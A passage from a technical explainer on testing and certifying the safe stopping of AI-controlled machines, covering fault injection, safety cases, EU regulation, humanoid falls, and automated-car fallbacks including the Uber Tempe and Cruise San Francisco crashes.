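| Full machine | The actual distance, posture and behaviour on restart | How often rare situations occur, or the effect of faults too dangerous to cause |

On a rig, the model determines how the simulated brakes behave. If it assumes a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rig reports a braking distance of 56 centimetres even if the robot's real brakes are worn out. It therefore makes sense to search for bad situations in simulation, measure the delays on a rig, and run the worst cases on the robot.

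Some faults, such as a drive overheating until it burns, would wreck the machine or endanger the testers. The team can cause such a fault in a single drive on a bench, but then has to work out what the rest of the robot would have done.

### A fault-injection campaign on driving software

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests of driving software. A workstation simulated the car and the traffic and sent camera images to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer used in robots. The Jetson ran one neural network for perception, another for planning, and a conventional controller. It sent driving commands back to the simulator 100 times a second.

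The faults included delayed camera images, which the software discards if the delay is too long. The table shows how often the car completed its manoeuvre in tests that engineers prepared by hand.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

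This is a good reason to test each fault in each operating state. A team that tested lost images only while the car was following another car would conclude that the software handles them well.

The campaign also flipped one, three or five bits in the software for perception, planning or control. Flips in perception generally did the least damage and flips in the controller did the most, because the controller's output goes straight to the steering and brakes. Testing only the neural networks would have missed the most sensitive part of the software.

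Yuan and Kurdahi contribute a language model that writes the test programs. On 200 combinations of fault and scenario that it had not seen in training, 96% of its programs for this software compiled and 93% of those ran, so about 89% were usable. They estimate that the model cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault would then take 203 hours, mostly to run the tests, instead of 440. But the generated tests were sometimes milder than hand-built ones. With 10% of images lost, the car completed 62.3% of its overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests, compared with 54.6% in the hand-built tests. An assessor who accepts generated tests should compare a sample of them with hand-built ones.

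These figures all count completed manoeuvres, not safe stops, so a car that gave up overtaking and stopped safely would presumably count as a failure. The brakes and tyres were simulated too.

### How a test can mislead

Faults that testers inject only in software may be less severe than real ones. When a tester kills a program, the operating system usually closes its network connections in an orderly way, and a drive may stop because it receives the closing message. No such message arrives when a cable breaks. To test how a humanoid responds to lost communication, Ding and colleagues therefore switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the wired link and halted the safety controller. Yuan and Kurdahi's bit flips have a similar weakness, because *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found that faults in a chip's circuits often corrupt results in other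 ways.

Blocking a camera is the easiest way to cause a camera fault, but the black image it produces may be the mildest such fault. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, GR00T still completed 51.6% of its tasks when the camera watching the scene went black. When that camera's image froze instead, neither GR00T nor π0.5 completed more than 9.3%.

Testing a robot with new brakes and no load can make it seem safer than it will be in use. The robot may need 56 centimetres to brake on the day of the test and 75 a year later, once the brakes have worn. An empty robot with its lift down can brake about twice as hard without tipping as a loaded one with its lift raised, so a test in that state can't show whether a loaded robot would fall over.

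Testers who know when the fault will come tend to choose a convenient moment, and they may already have a hand on the stop button. It is better to have a timer pick the moment at random, without anyone near the robot knowing it in advance. In Sun and colleagues' simulated humanoid runs, a stop would have failed at about 28% of moments. Ten stops at independent random moments would have had a 96% chance of including at least one failure, but ten stops at the same convenient moment might all have succeeded.

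Small numbers of trials are the most common weakness in published tests. *TeleHairing* (2026) describes a remote-controlled haircutting robot tested on a mannequin. In five trials, the team covered the visual marker that guides the robot and recorded one protective stop. They present the stop only as an observation and say that the other trials do not validate safety near a person's head. By contrast, *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot and reports that its remote emergency stop worked reliably when switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall.

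If every run succeeds, the formula for faultless encounters gives the highest failure rate that the runs can't rule out at 95% confidence.

| Test | Runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| *TeleHairing*, protective stop | 1 | 95% |
| *TeleHairing*, hidden marker | 5 | 45% |
| Ding and colleagues, lost communication | 12 | 22% |
| *Athena*, emergency stop in one setting | 1,000 | 0.3% |

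Even a thousand runs show only what the test measured. To measure the radio delay precisely, the rescue robot's team timed how long the power took to come back after they released the stop. That timing doesn't include the 300-millisecond timer that cuts the power when radio messages cease, or show how far the robot travels before it stops.

### The safety case

Test records, failure rates and certificates don't add up to a verdict until someone explains how they fit together. A *safety case* does this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, one branch could read:

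| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 1.5 m/s on a level floor, the robot stops before contact with a person who walks towards it |
| Argument | Contact can happen only if the scanner detects the person too late, the controller reacts too late or the robot brakes too weakly. With limits on all three, the robot needs 3.3 m, and the scanner detects a leg at 3.5 m |
| Evidence | The scanner's certificate and a measurement of its zone on this robot; timing records for the controller; braking tests with the heaviest box |

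An assessor challenges the case by looking for a way the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead. The scanner detects her at once, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can't stop in time. The team has to narrow the claim or make the robot slow down wherever a shelf could hide somebody. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot and the worker together cover 67 centimetres before the robot stops, leaving a gap of 33 centimetres, which is not enough for an outstretched arm.

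The evidence can also contradict the argument. The test matrix accepts a stop within 90 centimetres on worn brakes, which means a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, the robot needs to detect the walking worker almost 3.9 metres away, but its scanner zone ends at 3.5 metres. The robot could therefore pass every test in the matrix and still hit her. The team can enlarge the zone or replace the brakes sooner, when the deceleration falls to about 1.8 metres per second squared. If it replaces the brakes sooner, the limit for the worn-brake test drops to 77 centimetres.

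An assessor can also question where the evidence came from, including whether the tests used the software version that the customer will get and whether two apparently separate results rely on the same miscalibrated camera. The assessor should also ask for the failed runs, because a team that can't produce any has either not looked hard enough for failures or not kept its records. The assessor can then pick a row of the matrix and have the team repeat it, without notice, on a robot that has been working for a year.

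### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases about machines that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), uses light road vehicles as the worked example and contains long lists of prompts, many of which also suit other ground vehicles. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

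UL 4600 prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, but not the design or the test results. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Phil Koopman of the safety company Edge Case Research says, "We're not standardizing the product." The required topics make it harder to leave out an awkward subject such as a dirty sensor, but a team can address every topic and still rely on braking tests done with new brakes. UL 4600 therefore works best alongside standards that set technical requirements. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines it with an ISO document on automated driving and uses both throughout the vehicle's life.

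### Which changes force a repeat

A safety case describes the machine as it was when the team tested it. An updated planner may raise the lift while driving or pass closer to shelves, even if the brakes haven't changed. The team should compare the speeds and postures in the new planner's logs with those in the test matrix, and add rows for any that the old tests didn't cover.

After retraining the person detector, the team must repeat every test row that uses a dummy, along with the staged encounters used to measure the detector's miss rate. Some of these encounters must be new each time, because if the developers keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same 500 scenes, a pass mainly shows that it has learned those scenes. After fitting a new camera, the team must repeat the dummy rows and the rows with frozen, black and late images.

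Brakes wear even when nobody changes the machine, so they need scheduled tests. If monthly tests give decelerations of 2.0, 1.95 and 1.9 metres per second squared, and the decline continues at that rate, the brakes will reach their minimum of 1.8 in about two months. The site can replace them before then. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), supports such checks. Where applicable, it requires that users be able to test the safety functions and that the maker supply any special equipment they need.

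The regulation requires a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*, a change that the maker did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective measures, either guards or devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever carries out such a modification takes on the maker's duties. Retraining that the maker planned does not meet the definition, even if the new detector misses more people. The team therefore needs its own, stricter rule for when to repeat the tests.

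### Who must check in the European Union, and by when

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may keep selling individual machines that reached the market before then, but a robot first supplied in February 2027 must comply with the Regulation even if its design is years old. Cars fall under separate rules.

Who checks the robot depends on what the AI does. A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

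| Part of the warehouse robot | Who must check it |
|---|---|
| Robot whose AI only plans the work | The maker |
| Scanner and safety controller sold as separate products | Their supplier, if it follows official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Learned detector that triggers the stop | A notified body, if the detector has "self-evolving behaviour" |

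The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's quality system or verify each unit. When the detector is built into the robot, the notified body has to assess only the detector's system, so the maker still has to assess the rest of the robot.

The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving behaviour". The words suggest a system that keeps learning after its sale, which would exclude a detector that stops learning before delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads them more broadly and includes models that learned only during training. A maker who checks such a detector without an outside assessor risks an authority taking the broader view. The broader reading also seems safer because learned detectors are hard to test.

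The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, would have added its own requirements for safety components in machines. In July 2026 the European Union changed course with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which limits the Act's direct application to machinery. The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, the dates are:

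| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus took effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including the checks by notified bodies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to uses that it lists by purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date. The AI Act's own high-risk rules start for safety components in products that it still covers directly, such as medical devices |

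The two laws also define a safety component differently. The Machinery Regulation limits the term to parts sold separately, while the AI Act includes any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A detector that a robot maker develops for its own robots is therefore a safety component only under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation covers such built-in systems in a separate entry on its list.

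*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) in effect replies that the law reorganises the duties without abandoning them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

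The gap is smaller for the stop itself than for duties specific to AI. From January 2027, a fault in a machine's hardware or control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, whether or not AI is involved. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their safety decisions, and that data must be available for a year. This data is meant for authorities checking compliance, so a forklift driver whose brake failed might never learn why.

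Makers may use the AI Act's official standards to show that they comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers quality management, so a maker can't use it to show that a robot brakes in time.

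## Robots, from fixed arms to humanoids

A robot arm bolted to the floor is close to ideal for a safe stop. Its brakes hold it up without power, and people beyond its reach are out of danger. A robot on wheels can drive up to people who thought they were out of reach. A walking robot can do that too, and it falls over when it loses power.

### The fixed arm under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace, and both have new 2025 editions. According to IBF Solutions, Part 1 now has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, whose control functions usually need only PL b. Most robots stay in the stricter class. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the old standard often required PL d for every safety function, whereas the new one sets a level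 for each function according to its risk.

Part 2 has also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions lists three ways to share the workspace, and the guide *Cobot Safety* adds monitored standstill as a fourth. A site can combine these methods.

| Method | What the robot does | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | Stops when a person enters and stays still, under power, until the person leaves | Detection of the person, braking, standstill monitor |
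| Hand-guided control | Moves as the operator leads it, at limited speed | Speed limit |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows as a person comes closer, and stops below a minimum distance | Distance measurement, speed measurement, braking |
| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but not hard enough to injure | Limits on force and speed, and a blunt tool |

In speed and separation monitoring, the minimum distance between a person and a robot arm depends on how fast the arm is moving. Suppose the arm's tool approaches a person at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes in another 0.3. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres in that time and the tool covers 25, so the two must be at least 89 centimetres apart when the stop begins. If the tool moves at 0.25 metres per second, with the same deceleration, the minimum falls to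 about 31 centimetres. Both distances need extra margin for outstretched hands and measurement errors.

Power and force limiting works without detecting people before contact, so a frozen camera doesn't affect it. But its safety depends on what the robot is holding. A push that is harmless with a rubber pad can cause a serious injury with a screwdriver, so an AI planner that chooses its own tools can make a harmless push dangerous without exceeding any limit.

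Some accidents happen because the robot receives no signal to stop. Michigan State University summarises the death of a maintenance technician on a welding line with three robot cells in a row, each with its own interlocked gate. She entered through the third cell's gate to deal with a problem on its robot, and apparently stepped over a lowered door into the middle cell. The gates of the first two cells stayed shut, and the first cell's robot, about 3 metres away, reached into the middle cell with a part and crushed her head against a fixture. The state cited her employer because nobody had locked out the robots. A gate interlock can't detect a person who enters a cell without opening its gate, so an assessor has to check every way of getting from one cell to the next.

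### When the base drives

ISO 10218 covers arms that travel on an additional axis, such as a rail, but according to BSI it does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that makers may now have to explain how an arm's speed limit applies while its base is moving, and describes this as puzzling.

The arm's speed can add to the speed of the base. If the warehouse robot limits its arm to 0.25 metres per second relative to the base, and the base drives at 1.5, the gripper can approach a worker at 1.75 metres per second. A given mass then carries 49 times as much kinetic energy as it would at 0.25. An assessor therefore learns little about a collision on the move from a force limit verified with the base parked. The simplest remedy is to keep the arm folded while the base is moving.

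A light curtain beside a fixed arm monitors a stationary boundary, but a mobile robot carries its safety sensors with it, and they cover only part of its surroundings. In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reconstructs the accident from preliminary data.

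When its sensors detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm, then resumed by itself once somebody removed the obstacle. Investigators believe that a strip of plastic wrap under the raised forks had triggered the sensors, and that the man bent or knelt under the forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him, to pull it out. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

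The protective stop had worked, but it ended while a person was in danger. The manufacturer's manual instructed workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, because the forklift would then have needed a manual reset. But torn plastic frequently set off the alarms, and people who clear the same obstruction every day are likely to skip a step that seems unnecessary.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) lists the state's recommendations that employers adopt the manufacturer's safety requirements, train workers and check that they follow the procedure. Changing the machine would be more dependable. For example, whenever it stops with the forks raised, it could stay stopped until somebody resets it from a place with a clear view underneath them. Nobody knows how often such restarts injure people because,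 as the paper notes, US injury records had no standard code for robots.

An American series of standards covers industrial mobile robots. ISO also has a standard at the working-draft stage, but that draft excludes robots that have to balance.

### The Siemens humanoid cell

No existing standard covers the movement a walking robot makes to stop. Ding and colleagues at Siemens, whose emergency-stop figures appeared earlier, wanted to find exactly where the assessment of such a stop fails. They surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with safety equipment that established methods can assess, then examined what those methods could not assess.

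The G1 walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picks up a cube one inch across and drops it. Its workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the edge, and a light curtain guards the one open side. A stop runs like this:

1. A person or the robot breaks the light curtain, or somebody presses the emergency stop.
2. A fail-safe input module passes the signal to a safety controller outside the robot.
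3. The controller sends a stop message by radio. The protocol, PROFIsafe, numbers and checks every message, and a watchdog supervises the connection.
4. A control program on the robot's own computer receives the message and orders the walking policy to halt.
5. The walking policy brings the robot to a balanced stand and keeps it there.

The stop stays in effect until an operator clears the curtain or releases the button, and then acknowledges the stop on a control panel. A laser scanner also stops the robot in front of obstacles, but Ding and colleagues leave it out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable or independent it is.

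The parts outside the robot are certified components of a type that can reach performance level e, but Ding and colleagues haven't yet calculated a figure for this particular set. The fourth and fifth steps, which replace the contactors in the Siemens reference design, run on an ordinary Linux computer with no safety rating, so the team claims no performance level for the complete stop.

They did narrow down the problem. The robot's control program is a standard type of industrial software, so the stop message arrives at a well-defined point. The greatest uncertainty begins where this program hands over to the manufacturer's walking policy. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows how often that policy fails or whether it detects its own faults.

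The arrangement also has a common-cause weakness. PROFIsafe detects lost or damaged messages, which is enough if a machine can respond by cutting its power. On the G1, the program that has to respond shares onboard computing with the walking policy. If a fault stops both, the robot can't receive a stop message, respond to a lost one or stay upright.

### How long the humanoid takes to stop

Ding and colleagues give a time for each link and record where it came from.

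| Link | Source of the figure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | Data sheet | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | Configured | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | Measured | 15–40 ms |
| Stop message travels by radio | Configured and measured | 30–39 ms; watchdog limit 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | Measured | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | Measured on video | 0.3–1.0 s |

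The reported worst case is about 1.1 seconds. This is consistent with an ordinary radio delay of 39 milliseconds, which brings the sum of the longest times to 1.12 seconds. But a message can take almost 192 milliseconds before the watchdog reacts, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. An assessor should use the larger figure because weak radio signals are common in factories.

The paper includes the ISO 13855 distance formula but gives no resulting distance. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, a person covers 2.04 metres in 1.27 seconds and 1.79 metres in 1.12 seconds, before any allowance for a hand reaching through the curtain. The cell is only 3 by 1.5 metres. If the open side is a long one, no point inside is 2 metres from it, so the curtain has to stand well outside the cell. If it is a short one, either the robot has to stay in the farthest metre or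 the curtain has to stand well outside the cell.

These distances assume that the robot isn't walking towards the curtain. If it approaches at 0.5 metres per second and slows steadily over the final second, it comes nearly 40 centimetres closer. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to.

The team has published results for one kind of stop, triggered by a loss of communication. They caused the loss in four ways, including disconnecting an antenna and halting the safety controller, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

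That is encouraging, but at 95% confidence, 12 trials without a fall are consistent with a fall probability of up to about 22%, and the three trials of any one method with up to 63%. Ding and colleagues say that the times match the watchdog limit plus the robot's stopping time, but those two add up to at most about 1.2 seconds, and the slowest stop took 1.3. One of the supposed worst-case values is probably a little too low. None of the four methods stopped the robot's own computer, the fault that could disable the watchdog's response and the robot's balance together.

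The test plan also has people break the light curtain and press the button while the robot walks or handles the cube, with 20 to 30 trials of each where possible. Those results are not yet available, so there is no count of how often the robot falls when the light curtain, the cell's main protection, stops it.

### Why the phase of the step matters

The time the robot takes to come to a standstill varies from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, partly because the stop command can arrive at any point in a step. With both feet on the floor, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, putting the foot down at or near the *capture point*, the place where a step would bring its body to rest.

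The capture point moves away while the foot is still in the air. Suppose, in a simple pendulum model, that the robot's centre of gravity is 0.7 metres high and passes over the supporting foot at 0.5 metres per second. To stop in one step, the robot would have to put its other foot down 13 centimetres ahead of the supporting one if it could do so immediately, 28 centimetres ahead after 0.2 seconds, and half a metre ahead after 0.35 seconds. A small robot may not be able to step that far, in which case it needs several steps to stop, or it falls.

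Ding and colleagues point out that stopping a humanoid too abruptly can push it beyond what its balance control can correct, so a stop meant to protect somebody causes a fall. For a fixed arm with good brakes, a shorter stopping time is nearly always better, but how fast a humanoid can safely stop changes from moment to moment.

The protective distance has to be calculated for the phase in which the robot takes longest to stop, when it is on one foot. Testers could divide the walking cycle into ten parts and trigger the stop in each, with and without a load in the robot's hands. The paper doesn't report the phase in which its 12 trials began, so they may not include the worst phase. A monitor such as PRISM could warn that a stop would fail if triggered now, but Ding and colleagues note that a learned prediction doesn't provide the failure rate required for a certificate.

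### Is it a category 1 stop?

Ding and colleagues write that the halt "tentatively" resembles stop category 1. A category 1 stop cuts the power once the machine has stopped, but the G1 needs power to stay standing. The halt looks more like category 2 under the definitions in IEC 60204-1.

The difference matters because ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. If the halt belongs to category 2, the red button on this cell does not provide an emergency stop that meets the standard, however reliably the robot stands still. The team says the halt cannot be classified definitively until someone has verified the robot's internal stopping behaviour, including whether and when the power goes off.

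An earlier version of Digit, a warehouse humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, had a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then installed a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes this as a stop in which the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over. The final power cut is harmless only if the robot is supported or in a posture it can hold without power.

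Agility Robotics did not think this was enough to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers. Its new model, Digit 5, is designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if it needs to. Sitting is a promising safe state because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall.

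The company's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, which is a lot for humanoids. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, those hours would support only a dangerous failure rate of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of PL a. The earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how well Digit 5 detects a person standing next to it.

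### Three ways to deal with a fall

Any biped can fall if a motor breaks or its walking policy crashes, whatever stop its designers intended. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. A uniform rigid rod of that size would release about 220 joules as it toppled, compared with 147 joules for the 10-kilogram box that fell from the warehouse robot's gripper. The rod's upper end would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. Developers can try to soften the fall, slow it or keep people out of its way.

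*Controlled falling* uses the motors to land more gently. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of falling by contact force, energy of motion and load on the joints. An uncontrolled fall was worst on all three. The policy trained for falling did best on contact force and energy of motion, but its joint load was slightly higher because it used the joints to resist the fall. On contact force and joint load, a policy without this training did worse than holding a fixed pose, so moving during a fall doesn't necessarily help.

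These measures concern damage to the robot. A movement that protects its head or hands could swing an arm into someone nearby, and a robot can land softly and still crush a person's foot. *SafeFall* (2025) reports that most earlier work took place in simulation or on small robots, and that many methods handled only simplified bodies or certain directions of fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single learned policy for preventing falls, softening them and getting up again. This avoids an abrupt switch between controllers, but one software fault can disable all three functions.

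*Damping* makes the joints resist movement, which should slow the folding of knees and hips so that the robot sinks instead of collapsing. Synapticon's *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots* describes a function called Safe Active Damping, which the drive manufacturer says keeps a humanoid upright in a controlled manner while each drive monitors its own speed and torque. But damping alone can't hold a leaning robot upright, because it only opposes movement and doesn't push the body back. Once the robot tips over the edge of its feet, stiff joints only make it fall as a rigid body. If the product does keep a robot standing, it must also control the robot's balance, and the assessor has to ask how the balance control can fail.

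Synapticon calls its architecture certifiable, which is a weaker claim than saying it has been certified, and its summary contains no test results. The company is a partner in the RPTU project on humanoid safety, which still lists a certifiable onboard safety computer and a new certification procedure among its goals.

*Keeping people out of the fall zone* is the only one of the three that still works when everything on the robot has failed, provided the barrier can withstand the fall. Synapticon proposes adding the length of the fall zone to the protective distance. For the Siemens cell, the G1's height adds 1.3 metres to the earlier 2.04 metres, making the distance more than 3.3 metres, which is longer than the cell itself. A fall from a slight lean also takes about a second, during which a person who doesn't notice it can walk another 1.6 metres towards the robot.

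Such distances are hard to accept in a factory that bought humanoids to work beside people. A solid barrier needs much less space, as does a robot that sits down before anyone comes near. Until somebody can reliably estimate how often a humanoid falls, distance or a barrier has to protect people. Controlled falling and damping are still worth having because they may reduce the harm if a person gets too close.

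### ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, a standard in development, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots can all fall under the standard. According to BSI's entry for the proposal, existing standards don't cover them because ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites.

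ISO lists the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun its consultation on the text. Members can still change the requirements, so a maker can't yet claim to comply with a finished standard. DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the draft as a European and German standard.

Even when finished, it will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots that a person steers continuously. Part 1 deals with the robot alone, and a separate Part 2 will deal with its integration, including where to put the light curtain in the Siemens cell.

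China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua (周 and 张, 2026). The consultation is about whether to start work on these standards, so there are no requirements yet for how a humanoid must stop.

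## Road vehicles that stop in traffic

An automated car can stop, apply its parking brake and still leave its passengers in danger, because the traffic around it keeps moving. Nobody can put a barrier around it, as a factory can around a humanoid robot. The assessor therefore has to check where the car will stop as well as whether it will.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated car that can't finish its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that makes a crash less likely. The car may need to stop because something has broken, because a human driver hasn't responded to a request to take over, or because it has left its *operational design domain*, the range of roads, weather and speeds its maker designed the system for.

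A minimal risk condition only has to reduce risk, not minimise it. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes a similar definition from the engineering association SAE, which also requires only a reduced risk. A car stopped in the fast lane at night is probably safer than one that drives on without working sensors, so it could meet the definition even if there was an empty hard shoulder beside it.

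Stanford CIS (2022) proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best one the car can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the best one it could reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose a car's main computer fails on a motorway while its steering, brakes and sensors still work. If the maker installed a backup controller that can brake but not change lanes, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane, but the expected one is a stop on the shoulder.

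An assessor should judge the car against the expected condition. Otherwise a maker could lower the standard for its own car by leaving out the equipment needed to do better.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or further on

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) is a standard for the manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. It distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the road shoulder and covers when a car may switch from one to the other. A car with enough working equipment can also continue to an exit or a car park. The table gives rough requirements for a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

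| Where the car stops | Steering | Braking | Drive power | Sensing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Enough to follow the lane | Yes | No | Lane markings and the vehicle ahead | About 8 seconds |
| On the shoulder | Enough to change lanes | Yes | Sometimes, to keep up speed | Also the lanes beside and behind it, and whether the shoulder is free | Perhaps 20 to 30 seconds |
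| At an exit or car park | Full | Yes | Yes | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving | Minutes |

Even stopping in the lane requires steering. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. If the steering fails while the car is pointing one degree off course, it crosses the line in less than two seconds, long before it has stopped, and even sooner on a bend.

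In an ordinary car the driver is the backup, because the steering wheel and brake pedal still work when the power assistance fails. A driverless car needs a second way to steer and to brake, each with its own power supply. It also needs a second computer with enough sensors to follow the lane, and to check the neighbouring lanes if the maker wants the car to reach the shoulder. A maker looking to save money would do better to leave out a backup for the drive motor. A car that loses its motor at motorway speed can coast for several hundred metres, which is often enough to reach the shoulder, but a car stopped at a junction cannot coast out of the way.

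When one of a vehicle's two steering channels fails, the risk of losing the other on the way to a safer stopping place can be very small. Suppose the remaining channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the next exit is 5 kilometres away. At 20 metres per second the trip takes just over four minutes, so the chance of losing the second channel on the way is less than one in a million. Standing in a live motorway lane for those four minutes is almost certainly more dangerous. This estimate holds only if the two channels fail independently. If both steering motors share a battery and the first failed because that battery is dying, the second may also fail before the vehicle reaches the exit.

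### Tempe, 2018: the fallback was a person

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
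| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and other object. After each change the software ignores her earlier positions, so it can't predict that she will cross |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises the danger and begins a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
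| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the car would slow gently and leave any further action to the operator. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed from 63 kilometres per hour to less than 30.

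The car also had a conventional automatic brake from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that brake active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, as she had been looking at her phone. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The safety function failed between detection and reaction. The software detected an object more than 100 metres away but relied on the operator to brake, and it warned her only a fifth of a second before impact. Nothing on board checked whether she was paying attention. Assessors should have asked how long an inattentive operator takes to brake after an alert, which is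 realistically well over a fifth of a second, and what the car does during that time.

### San Francisco, 2023: the car that moved again

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise and published their findings in January 2024. The sequence was:

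1. The Cruise car braked but hit the woman, ran over her and stopped.
2. Its software registered a collision but took it for an impact on the side of the car.
3. The programmed response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane, so the car set off towards the kerb.
4. It dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 kilometres per hour.
5. It stopped for good when it detected abnormal wheel movement, which it interpreted as a fault in the car.

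One of the side cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

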